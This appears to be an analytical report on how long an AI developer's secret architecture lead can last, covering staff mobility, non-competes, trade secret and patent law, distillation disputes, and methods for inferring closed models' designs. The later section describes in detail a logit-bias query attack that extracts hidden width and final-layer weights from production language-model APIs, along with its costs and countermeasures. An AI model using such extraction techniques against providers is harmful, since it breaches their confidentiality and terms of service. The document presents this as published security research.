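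Google DeepMind has since lost many senior people. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, has left Google twice. He first left after helping to build LaMDA, an early chatbot system, and co-founded the start-up Character.ai. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal to license the start-up's technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion (Kahn, 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*). In June 2026 he left again, this time for OpenAI. Days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was going to Anthropic.

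In August, four more researchers left Google to found a company called Discovery Loop. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals, who had led the Gemini models with Shazeer, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Google had lost two of Gemini's leaders in about seven weeks.

These researchers probably took very different knowledge to their new employers. Shazeer must have known Gemini's design in detail. Jumper last worked on AI coding tools at Google, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026 to speed up its pre-training research, but he came from his own start-up, so he brought experience rather than a competitor's current plans.

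Discovery Loop is a more direct case for architecture because its founders want to automate machine-learning experiments, which they think could lead to designs beyond the transformer. The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026) reports that Google is a founding investor and will work with the company on research into machine-learning systems. Google therefore has a stake in its former researchers' new work.

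Meta hired many researchers for its superintelligence laboratories. In April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the results an open question. Meta also had far more compute than most developers, so even a clear success would have been hard to attribute to knowledge the new staff brought with them.

Famous departures don't show how quickly a secret would spread. Estimating that would require knowing what share of the people with access to it move to a competitor each year, and companies don't publish that figure. Epoch AI notes that researchers move from rich laboratories to poorer ones, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and also the other way. It adds that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement should therefore spread a secret faster between American companies than from America to China.

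### Where a company can keep people out of a rival

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or starting a competing business for a set time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google are based, bans these clauses. A researcher there can leave one laboratory and start at another almost immediately, and the old employer has to rely on confidentiality terms.

Other American states allow non-competes, under widely differing rules. A 2025 Florida law, passed after lobbying by the hedge fund Citadel, permits terms of up to four years, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission proposed a national ban on most non-competes, but courts ruled against it. In autumn 2026, *Non-competes*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, described the proposal as on hold.

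English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer, such as confidential information. The law sets no maximum length and generally does not require employers to pay people while the restriction lasts. Former employees of London-based Google DeepMind told Business Insider that people working on Gemini often had six-month restrictions and that senior researchers could have a full year, TechSpot reports. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former employee as saying of a year's wait, "That's forever in AI." Google said its contracts matched market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively".

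British law may soon change. On 29 September 2026, 22 founders and executives, several of them from AI start-ups, published a letter asking the government to ban lengthy restrictions on people who have left a job. Koopman (2026) reports in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* that the signatories also want limits on long notice periods. On 9 October, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation, and the Autumn Budget confirmed the plan.

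At the end of November the government had still not chosen between a ban, a maximum length and a salary threshold. It expects to consult again before it sets out its detailed position in early 2027. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) traces reviews and proposals back to 2016, including a three-month limit announced in 2023, none of which became law. Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026) describes a survey of the law firm's employer clients, in which the most common preference was for no change. Those who accepted a limit preferred 6 or 12 months.

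For now, the rules favour a laboratory that keeps its most valuable project in London. It can hire from San Francisco without much delay, while a Californian company that hires one of its senior researchers may have to wait a year for them to start. A company could restrict its staff further by putting a secret project in Florida, but it would first have to persuade sought-after researchers to accept terms that few of their peers elsewhere face.

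Quantitative trading firms, which Leopold Aschenbrenner cited as proof that private companies can keep secrets, can use contracts to delay employees' moves to competitors, and they do so heavily. Portfolio managers at leading London hedge funds often have to wait 18 months to two years before joining a competitor, and an analyst might wait a year. The firms' success in keeping secrets is therefore a poor guide to what a Californian AI company could do.

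Enforcing a non-compete can be slow even where the law allows it. Damien Couture, a French quantitative trader, told The Irish Times that he and his family went through "seven, eight months of hell" after a former employer sued him over one, though he still thinks companies need them. A dispute that long would take up much of the 10-month lead that an AI company gets from a tenfold gain.

### What economists have found about mobility

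The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helps explain why Silicon Valley outgrew Route 128, the older technology district around Boston. Each firm would rather keep its own engineers, so none has a reason to give up its non-competes alone, but all can gain when engineers carry knowledge from firm to firm. A ban that covers every firm solves the problem. The British founders made the same argument in 2026 when they called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem". However, Gilson relied on law and history and did not measure how often people moved.

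In 2006, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer used data from a monthly American household survey to compare how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. Those in Silicon Valley moved more often than those in computer clusters outside California, and clusters elsewhere in California had rates similar to Silicon Valley's. In other industries, Californians moved no more often than anyone else. This pattern is consistent with California's ban on noncompete agreements increasing job changes in computing, though other differences between California and the rest of the country could also contribute.

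In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, which allowed a cleaner test of their effect. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce the clauses. Mobility fell in Michigan relative to those states, and it fell most among inventors with skills specific to one firm or a narrow technical field.

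Researchers with inside knowledge of a new architecture resemble that last group, so a non-compete should hold them back more than it does an average engineer. But patents are an uncertain way to track people, because patent records don't show the move of an inventor who never files again. All of these studies also measure how often people move, which is only indirect evidence of how much knowledge they take with them. Mondaq's article calls the wider research divided and says it is very difficult to tell whether California's rule caused Silicon Valley's success.

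A company with one large secret risks losing more than it gains when researchers change employers. It can learn competitors' smaller improvements by hiring their staff, but each departure could give away the design that puts it ahead. Greater mobility could also speed up progress for everyone, which would shorten the lead slightly.

### Paid notice and retention pay

A British employer can also delay a researcher who has resigned by putting him or her on garden leave, which means staying home on full salary and benefits until the notice period ends. The researcher is still an employee and can't start elsewhere. He or she also stops seeing new results, so what he or she knows gradually becomes out of date. If the company then tries to enforce a non-compete as well, a court may take the time spent on garden leave into account.

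Employers can also combine the two or exchange one for the other. The Irish Times reports that Greg Wilk, now chief technology officer of the energy start-up Fuse, had an 18-month non-compete in his previous contract, but his old employer settled for six months of garden leave because he was moving to a different industry. An AI researcher joining a direct competitor could expect a less generous settlement. Some British employers lengthened their notice periods after the government proposed the three-month limit in 2023, so limiting non-competes alone might change little. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said the government will also look at long notice periods.

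In California, employers delay departures mainly with retention pay, usually shares or a bonus that an employee receives only by staying until a certain date. Employees can still leave, but they forfeit the pay, and a rival may have to make up the loss to hire them. Google's $2.7 billion deal to bring back Shazeer is an extreme example of what a company will pay to rehire a researcher, though the deal also bought a technology licence, and he stayed for less than two years.

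Retention pay is more practical for a small group than for a whole company. Paying 50 people who know a design an extra $2 million each would cost $100 million a year, which a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single model can afford. The same offer to 1,000 people would cost $2 billion a year. But if other companies hear about large payments to a few researchers, they learn whom to approach.

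### A six- or twelve-month bar against a lead

The yearly rate at which departing staff leak a design is roughly the number of insiders, multiplied by the share who join a competitor each year and by the chance that each of them passes the design on. With 50 insiders and 10% for each of the other two figures, the rate is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year, the same invented rate used earlier to estimate how long a secret lasts. If half of those who moved passed the design on, the rate would be 2.5 a year, and staff movement alone would end the secret in about five months on average.

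Keeping the design within a small group lowers the number of insiders, retention pay lowers the share who leave, and confidentiality agreements lower the chance that a leaver will pass the design on. A non-compete delays the effect of a departure without changing any of these figures. The next table assumes that no insider had left before the period began, that everyone obeys the restriction, and that the other routes keep their combined rate of 1.2 a year.

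| Restriction on staff | Average life of the secret | Chance that it lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 months | 18% |
| Three-month bar (the British limit proposed in 2023) | 7.8 months | 21% |
| Six-month bar | 8.4 months | 23% |
| Twelve-month bar | 9.1 months | 30% |
| Retention pay that halves departures | 8.3 months | 23% |
| Nobody ever leaves | 10 months | 30% |

Even a twelve-month ban on joining a competitor extends the developer's lead by only two months, because rivals can still get the secret through theft, rediscovery or other routes while the researcher waits. Retention pay that halves departures extends the lead about as much as a six-month ban, and it is legal in California.

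The contracts affect how long a lead lasts but not its size. Suppose a researcher resigns on the day the holder finishes its model and tells a rival everything it needs to use the design once the new job starts. The rival has equal compute and takes three months to train a model with the design. It catches up after 3 months if the researcher can start immediately, after 9 months if a contract delays the start by six months, and after 15 months if the delay is twelve months. Until then, the holder keeps its whole lead, the size of which is about 5 months for a threefold gain and 10 months for a tenfold gain.

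A wait also reduces the value of knowing about a small improvement more than a large one. After six months at home, a researcher who knows only a 1.2× improvement may find that the new employer already has something just as good. A tenfold gain from a new architecture could take years of ordinary design work to match, so a researcher who knew about it would still be extremely valuable after a year's wait.

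Non-competes matter more when many people know the design, as they will around a release. If 200 people knew it instead of 50 and the other figures stayed the same, the secret would last less than 4 months on average without non-competes and about 8 months with twelve-month ones.

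## Trade secret law and patents

Contracts can delay a departing researcher, but they don't stop a thief or a rival that already has the design. A company whose design has leaked can go to court. Trade secret law protects information for as long as its owner keeps it secret. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for about 20 years, in exchange for publishing how it works.

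### What the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects

The main American statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets a company sue in federal court. To win, the company must show that the information was secret, that the secrecy gave it economic value, that the company took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant got or used it by improper means.

Information counts as secret if it is not generally known and competitors cannot easily discover it by lawful means. An unpublished architecture can qualify even if its description is short, because the Act covers all kinds of technical information and sets no minimum length. Records of failed experiments can qualify too. A company can't claim an idea that others have published. DeepSeek therefore could not have claimed hyper-connections, but it could have claimed its method of stabilising them if it had kept that method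 secret. Two companies that independently discover the same design can each own it as a trade secret, but both lose that protection if either releases an open-weight model that uses it.

Economic value is the easiest part of a trade secret claim to prove for a large efficiency gain, because the owner can point to the compute it saves. But that value has to come from others not knowing the secret, so the claim would be weaker for a design that runs well only on its owner's private chips.

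Courts require trade secret owners to take reasonable precautions, not perfect ones. The usual evidence is confidentiality agreements, limits on access to code, and logs of who opened which file. A defendant could use an account like Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 description of lax security at AI laboratories to argue that a developer's precautions were inadequate.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, breaking a duty of secrecy and persuading someone else to break one. A new employee's theft does not by itself make the employer liable. The secret's owner has to connect the employer to the theft, for example by showing that the employer acquired or used the secret and had reason to know where it came from.

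A court can then order the rival to stop using the design and to pay for the owner's losses and the rival's gains. If the rival acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that sum. American courts often limit such an order to the rival's head start, which is the time it would have needed to develop the design lawfully. If other companies would have found the design within 20 months, even a complete victory might protect it for only about that long.

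### What rivals may lawfully do

The Act expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). The Act therefore lets a rival buy access to the leader's model and try to infer the design from its answers, though the terms of service may forbid this. The rival may also make the same discovery independently, even if it started looking only because the leader succeeded.

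Employees may use their general skills in a new job. In some states a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar role elsewhere. California's courts reject this argument because it would work like a non-compete, which the state bans. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm that specialises in these disputes, adds that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation under Californian law, so the owner has to show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it.

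The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets defines them similarly and also permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. Courts there can keep goods off the market if their design benefits significantly from a stolen secret, and this power might extend to AI models. China protects trade secrets under its Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Since 2019, an owner can shift the burden of proof to the accused by presenting preliminary evidence, such as evidence that the accused had access to the secret and uses substantially the same information.

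### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied source files into a notes application and uploaded them as PDFs. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he made the uploads between May 2022 and May 2023, and prosecutors showed the jury evidence about more than 2,000 pages. The files covered Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom networking component. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document he circulated about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

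Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires proof the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The judge, Vince Chhabria, found too little evidence of such knowledge or intent and threw out the espionage counts in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

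Each remaining count carried up to 10 years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months, still well above the standard range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

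The proof was strong because Ding had copied files instead of memorising an idea. Prosecutors did not have to show that any product used the material, because taking it was the crime. But the penalty was small compared with the $100 million that Dario Amodei thinks some algorithmic secrets are worth. The risk of prison may still deter an individual more than the fine would deter a company. The conviction also could not undo the leak, since Ding had held the files in a personal account for well over a year before prosecutors charged him.

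### xAI against OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025 after eight xAI engineers and executives had left to work there. xAI claimed that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and that another had copied code to his own device. Both allegedly did this around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers, and both had been talking to the same OpenAI recruiter on the encrypted messaging service Signal.

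Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by the Daily Journal. She thought xAI might have claims against some of the employees, but it had sued only OpenAI and had not alleged that the employees used any stolen secrets there.

The revised complaint relied on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin was not persuaded that Li had disclosed any secrets in it, or that OpenAI had induced him to take any. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. On 15 June she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again. Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed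 Riden, drew the general rule from the February decision: "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one."

xAI did win something quickly in a separate case against Li. A court temporarily barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential material in his possession, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. But because Li never started work there, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took. The order that protected the secrets weakened the claim for damages.

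### Proving use inside a closed model

Even with better allegations, xAI would have had to prove that something in its code had influenced OpenAI's models. Plaintiffs can ordinarily use the rival's product as evidence. Autodesk, for example, got past an early challenge in one lawsuit because a competitor's program contained the same odd bugs as its own. Customers of a closed AI model see only its answers, which depend on data, scale and post-training as well as design.

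Beck Reed Riden thinks the most useful precedent is WeRide, a 2019 case about self-driving cars. WeRide's former chief executive founded a competitor, which publicly showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. The court accepted this as evidence of theft and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies during the case. The competitor had also placed its radar in the same position as WeRide, unlike most other companies, which supported the inference of theft.

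The same argument would be weaker for a language model. Suppose a company hires two of the leader's researchers and three months later releases a model ten times as efficient as its size would predict. A tenfold jump in a single model is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and outsiders rarely know how much compute a closed model used.

The decisive evidence would be in the rival's experiment logs and internal messages. A plaintiff can normally demand those only after the judge lets the case proceed, which requires plausible allegations that the rival acquired or used the secret. The plaintiff must also describe the secret precisely enough for the defendant to answer, which means explaining the design to the defendant's lawyers, usually under a confidentiality order. Every other competitor would also learn from the lawsuit that there is something worth finding.

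### Court time and lead time

The two cases took much longer than most leads at the frontier have lasted.

| Interval | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Ding's first upload to his indictment | 22 months |
| Ding's indictment to the verdict | 22 months |
| The verdict to Ding's sentence | 7 months |
| xAI's complaint to the first dismissal | 5 months |
| xAI's complaint to the final dismissal | 9 months |
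| OpenAI's longest unbroken lead on Epoch AI's index since September 2024 | 7 months |
| Illustrative average life of a secret, plus a three-month training run | 10 months |

xAI spent nine months on a case that ended before OpenAI had to produce its internal records. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article that argues against trading safety rules for speed, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Test scores are a rough guide to a lead, but the gap nearly closed in less time than it took to get from Ding's indictment to a verdict.

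Only temporary court orders work fast enough to preserve a lead of months. They are easiest to get against a named person who has copied files, as in Li's case. A final judgment years later can still take away the rival's profits, and that prospect may deter a large company with assets in the United States. It would probably deter a start-up in another country much less.

### Whether training on a rival's outputs is theft

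In distillation, one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. The leading American companies restrict this in their terms of use, so a customer who does it may be in breach of contract. A company can bring a contract claim only against someone who agreed to the terms, and it can normally recover no more than compensation. If distillation is also trade secret theft, the owner could seek higher damages, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges.

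The argument for theft is strongest when a company hides its model's reasoning traces and a rival extracts them through accounts opened under false names. The Act treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court also held that copying a huge number of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A company could argue that extracting millions of answers from a model is similar.

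However, a company that sells answers to the public can hardly call each answer a secret. Learning from a publicly sold product also resembles reverse engineering, which the Act allows. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, states that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries.

The US government's position falls between the two. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but call the Chinese companies' campaigns malicious, and accuse the companies of violating terms of use and extracting "proprietary functionalities". CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported this as an accusation of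 trade secret theft. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some do not.

China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. Chinese officials were more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to an American official. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

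According to the newsletter writer Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, the US government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October. Foreign organisations on that list need a licence to buy certain American goods. The government has since restricted access to computing power instead. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that covers foreign data centres renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. According to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. If that is right, the rule could delay Moonshot more than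 most lawsuits would.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it would be to prove what a company gained from distillation. The three agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot credits K3's improvement to a new architecture and denies that distillation produced the gains. Outsiders can inspect the design because Moonshot releases its weights, but they can't see the training data.

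A ban on distillation would help the owner of a secret architecture keep a larger lead, but it would not make the secret last longer, because distillation does not reveal the design.

### What a patent offers

A patent, unlike a trade secret, lets its holder sue a rival that finds the same design on its own. In return, the patent has to explain the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, often before they have decided whether to grant it. An American applicant who doesn't seek protection abroad can ask to keep the application confidential until the patent is granted.

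| How a rival gets the design | Does trade secret law forbid it? | Does a valid patent forbid using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, or staff who break a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who use only general skill | No | Yes, if they build the same design |
| Inference from the model's answers | Generally no | Yes |
| Independent rediscovery | No | Yes |
| Publication by the owner | No | Yes |

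The 18-month delay before a patent application is published is long compared with most leads. With the invented rates used earlier, which total 1.7 a year, a secret has an 8% chance of lasting 18 months, so publication then would shorten its average life by only about half a month. If the total rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.9, the chance rises to 24%. A patent therefore does the most harm in the unusual case where secrecy was working well. The company can limit this risk by withdrawing the application shortly before publication.

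If a developer keeps a design secret, a rival that rediscovers it could patent it, because the United States grants a patent to the first inventor to file. A company already using the design commercially has a defence only if it started at least a year before the rival filed, and many secrets would probably not last that long.

Patent law also excludes abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) the Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Attention can be written as a single formula, so an applicant would have to claim something more concrete, such as a computer system whose network has particular layers connected in a particular way. A claim that narrow is easier to get but also easier for a competitor to design around.

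An architecture patent is hard to enforce against a developer that keeps its model closed, because the patent holder needs some evidence before it sues and can't see which operations the model performs. It is easier to enforce against an open-weight developer, whose design anyone can inspect. An American patent also does little to stop training in another country, where the holder would need a local patent.

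Google's experience with the transformer suggests that a patent may do little to protect a lead. Google patented the design in the United States and also published it in a paper. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek all built their models on transformers, and the patent did not keep Google ahead of them. Large technology companies also hold many patents that they could use against one another, which gives each a reason not to sue first.

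### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publication might harm national security. The patent office then does not publish the application or grant the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The applicant can claim compensation for damage the order causes.

For a secret architecture, an order would remove the 18-month deadline and add legal penalties for disclosure. The owner could not sue for infringement, because no patent would exist yet, and might find it harder to share the design with foreign partners or staff. The order would not affect a competitor that found the design independently, though the competitor's own application might also receive an order. The Act covers only inventions the government learns about, usually from a patent application, so a company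 that never files is unlikely to receive an order. The government could still try to restrict the company under other laws.

### How much the law adds to a lead

Trade secret law mainly slows the spread of a design through leaks by departing staff and through theft. In the earlier illustration, these two routes had rates of 0.5 and 0.3 a year out of a total of 1.7, and the secret lasted 7 months on average. Those rates assume the law is already in place. If staff and thieves would pass on secrets twice as fast without it, the total would be 2.5 and the average would fall to about 5 months, so the law extends the secret by roughly 2 months. Stricter enforcement that halved both rates would add about 2 more months.

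| Strength of trade secret law | Total rate per year | Average life of the secret |
|---|---|---|
| No law (staff leaks and theft twice as fast) | 2.5 | 4.8 months |
| Present law | 1.7 | 7.1 months |
| Enforcement that halves both | 1.3 | 9.2 months |
| No staff leaks or theft at all | 0.9 | 13.3 months |

Even perfect enforcement leaves the average lead at about 13 months, because rivals can still rediscover the design, infer it or read about it. The gains also depend entirely on deterrence, because a court is unlikely to restore the owner's lead in time once a strong rival has trained a model with the design.

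A patent adds almost no protection during those months, because the owner can't sue for infringement until the patent office grants it, which often takes two years or more. The patent might bring in licence fees later if the design stays valuable for a decade, as the transformer has, and if competitors' use of it becomes visible. But competitors would already have the design by then.

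## What a model's behaviour reveals about its hidden design

A developer can lawfully learn about a rival's design by studying how its model behaves. Researchers have used this approach on several closed models to recover a few dimensions exactly and estimate size roughly, but their methods would struggle to identify an operation unknown outside the company.

### What the output scores give away

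Most language models end each step with the same calculation, whatever their internal design. The network reduces the text so far to a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width. It multiplies that list by a table of weights to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

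This difference in size exposes the width. Suppose a model had a width of 2 and only three tokens. If its two hidden numbers were a and b, its three scores might be a, b and a + b. The third score would always be the sum of the first two, which anyone could notice from a few outputs. In a real model of width h, after about h varied outputs, every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. An outsider can therefore find the width by counting the outputs needed to reach that point.

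Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface showed only the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bonus B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual favourite, R. Softmax divides every token's value by the same total, so the total cancels out when two log-probabilities are compared:

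log p(i) − log p(R) = z(i) + B − z(R)

Here z(i) is the score of token i before the bonus. Each query gave four scores relative to R, and the researchers could get as many scores as they needed by sending more queries.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
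| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) separately measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only push the measurement up. They thought the model probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token, because known transformers of that width have about that many, but added that a mixture-of-experts model could have many more in total.

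OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method of inferring a model's width from its outputs, or to make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had found that the method cost about a tenth as much when a customer could both set a logit bias and see log-probabilities, so a provider can forbid using the two together. A provider can also plant a false width. The researchers made GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide by feeding random numbers into extra columns of the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues note that an outsider can still recover the scores without log-probabilities, by adjusting the bias until a different token becomes the top choice. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, that takes about 800,000 queries per full output instead of 20,000.

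More recent work uses outputs mainly to identify models. Most models rescale their hidden numbers to a fixed length before the last layer, which puts every possible output on the surface of a particular ellipse in many dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) treats this ellipse as a signature. The computing time of the best known method for recovering it grows with the sixth power of the model's width, which puts large models out of practical reach. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), even the order in which a model ranks its tokens identifies it, and any change to the weights changes this signature completely. A rival with access to these rankings could tell that the leader had replaced its model but would learn nothing about how the new one works.

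### Why the method stops at the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that a better technique may not help, because networks that differ inside can produce the same outputs, and then no number of queries can tell them apart. In one small test network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a hidden table could change without affecting any output, because no input reached the directions those weights act on. Khilar also widened a hidden layer from 32 units to 34 without changing the outputs, by adding two units that cancelled each other.

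Khilar, an independent researcher, tested only toy networks, and the note leaves open whether a similar limit holds for realistic models. The note also shows that outputs can reveal a little more than the width, such as which of two common methods a model uses to rescale its hidden numbers. In another toy network, the outputs spread over 40 dimensions but had only about 8 independent ways to vary, which revealed a narrow nonlinear layer.

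The width is a poor clue to a new architecture because the calculation works for any network that ends in this kind of layer. A transformer and a radically different successor of the same width would give the same result.

### Size from price and speed

A larger model needs more arithmetic and more memory traffic for each token, so it usually costs more to run and answers more slowly. In the Epoch AI newsletter *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) used speed and price to estimate the size of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million.

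Erdil assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters. He used Epoch AI's model of serving costs to estimate how fast and how cheaply Nvidia H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a version about an eighth of the size, with around 200 billion parameters. He said the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2, so the true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 400 billion.

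Erdil's method compares GPT-4o with scaled-down versions of GPT-4 and assumes that the two have similar designs, so a secret efficiency gain can look like a smaller model. If OpenAI had found an architecture that needed a quarter of the computation per token, for example, he would have estimated the model at about a quarter of its real size.

Prices are also business decisions. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model in the comparison with BDH-CQ, by about 80%. An outsider can't tell from the price alone whether OpenAI changed the model, improved its software or accepted a lower profit.

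### Size from obscure facts

A measure of size that is independent of design would help to separate these explanations. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) proposes one based on memory for obscure facts. A better design may let a smaller network reason well, but a model can't work out by reasoning the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store it. Li asked models 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their known sizes. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Models released in 2026 scored no higher than models of the same size from 2023.

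The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the code and found two main faults. The program raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They did not trust that number either, and took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to its settings.

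Li agreed, replying that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper and code in about four days, and that different reasonable settings gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". A later revision gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method also puts Claude Opus 4.8 at about a seventh of the size of Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

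The questions may be more useful for tracing a model's ancestry. Models trained separately almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of the questions that both got wrong. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the figure was 89%, which is based on only nine questions but fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update. A new architecture normally needs a new pre-training run, so a model that repeats its predecessor's mistakes probably has the same architecture. The versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 shared few errors, which suggests that OpenAI retrained between them, though it could have done so without changing the architecture.

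### Response times and the design of attention

The clearest recent clue to an architectural difference comes from timing. Epoch AI noticed in 2026 that OpenAI doubled its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens while Anthropic charged the same rate at any length, and it tested whether the models also slowed down differently. Its researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, told the model to reply only "OK", and timed the first word. They fitted the results with

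T = α + βx + γx²

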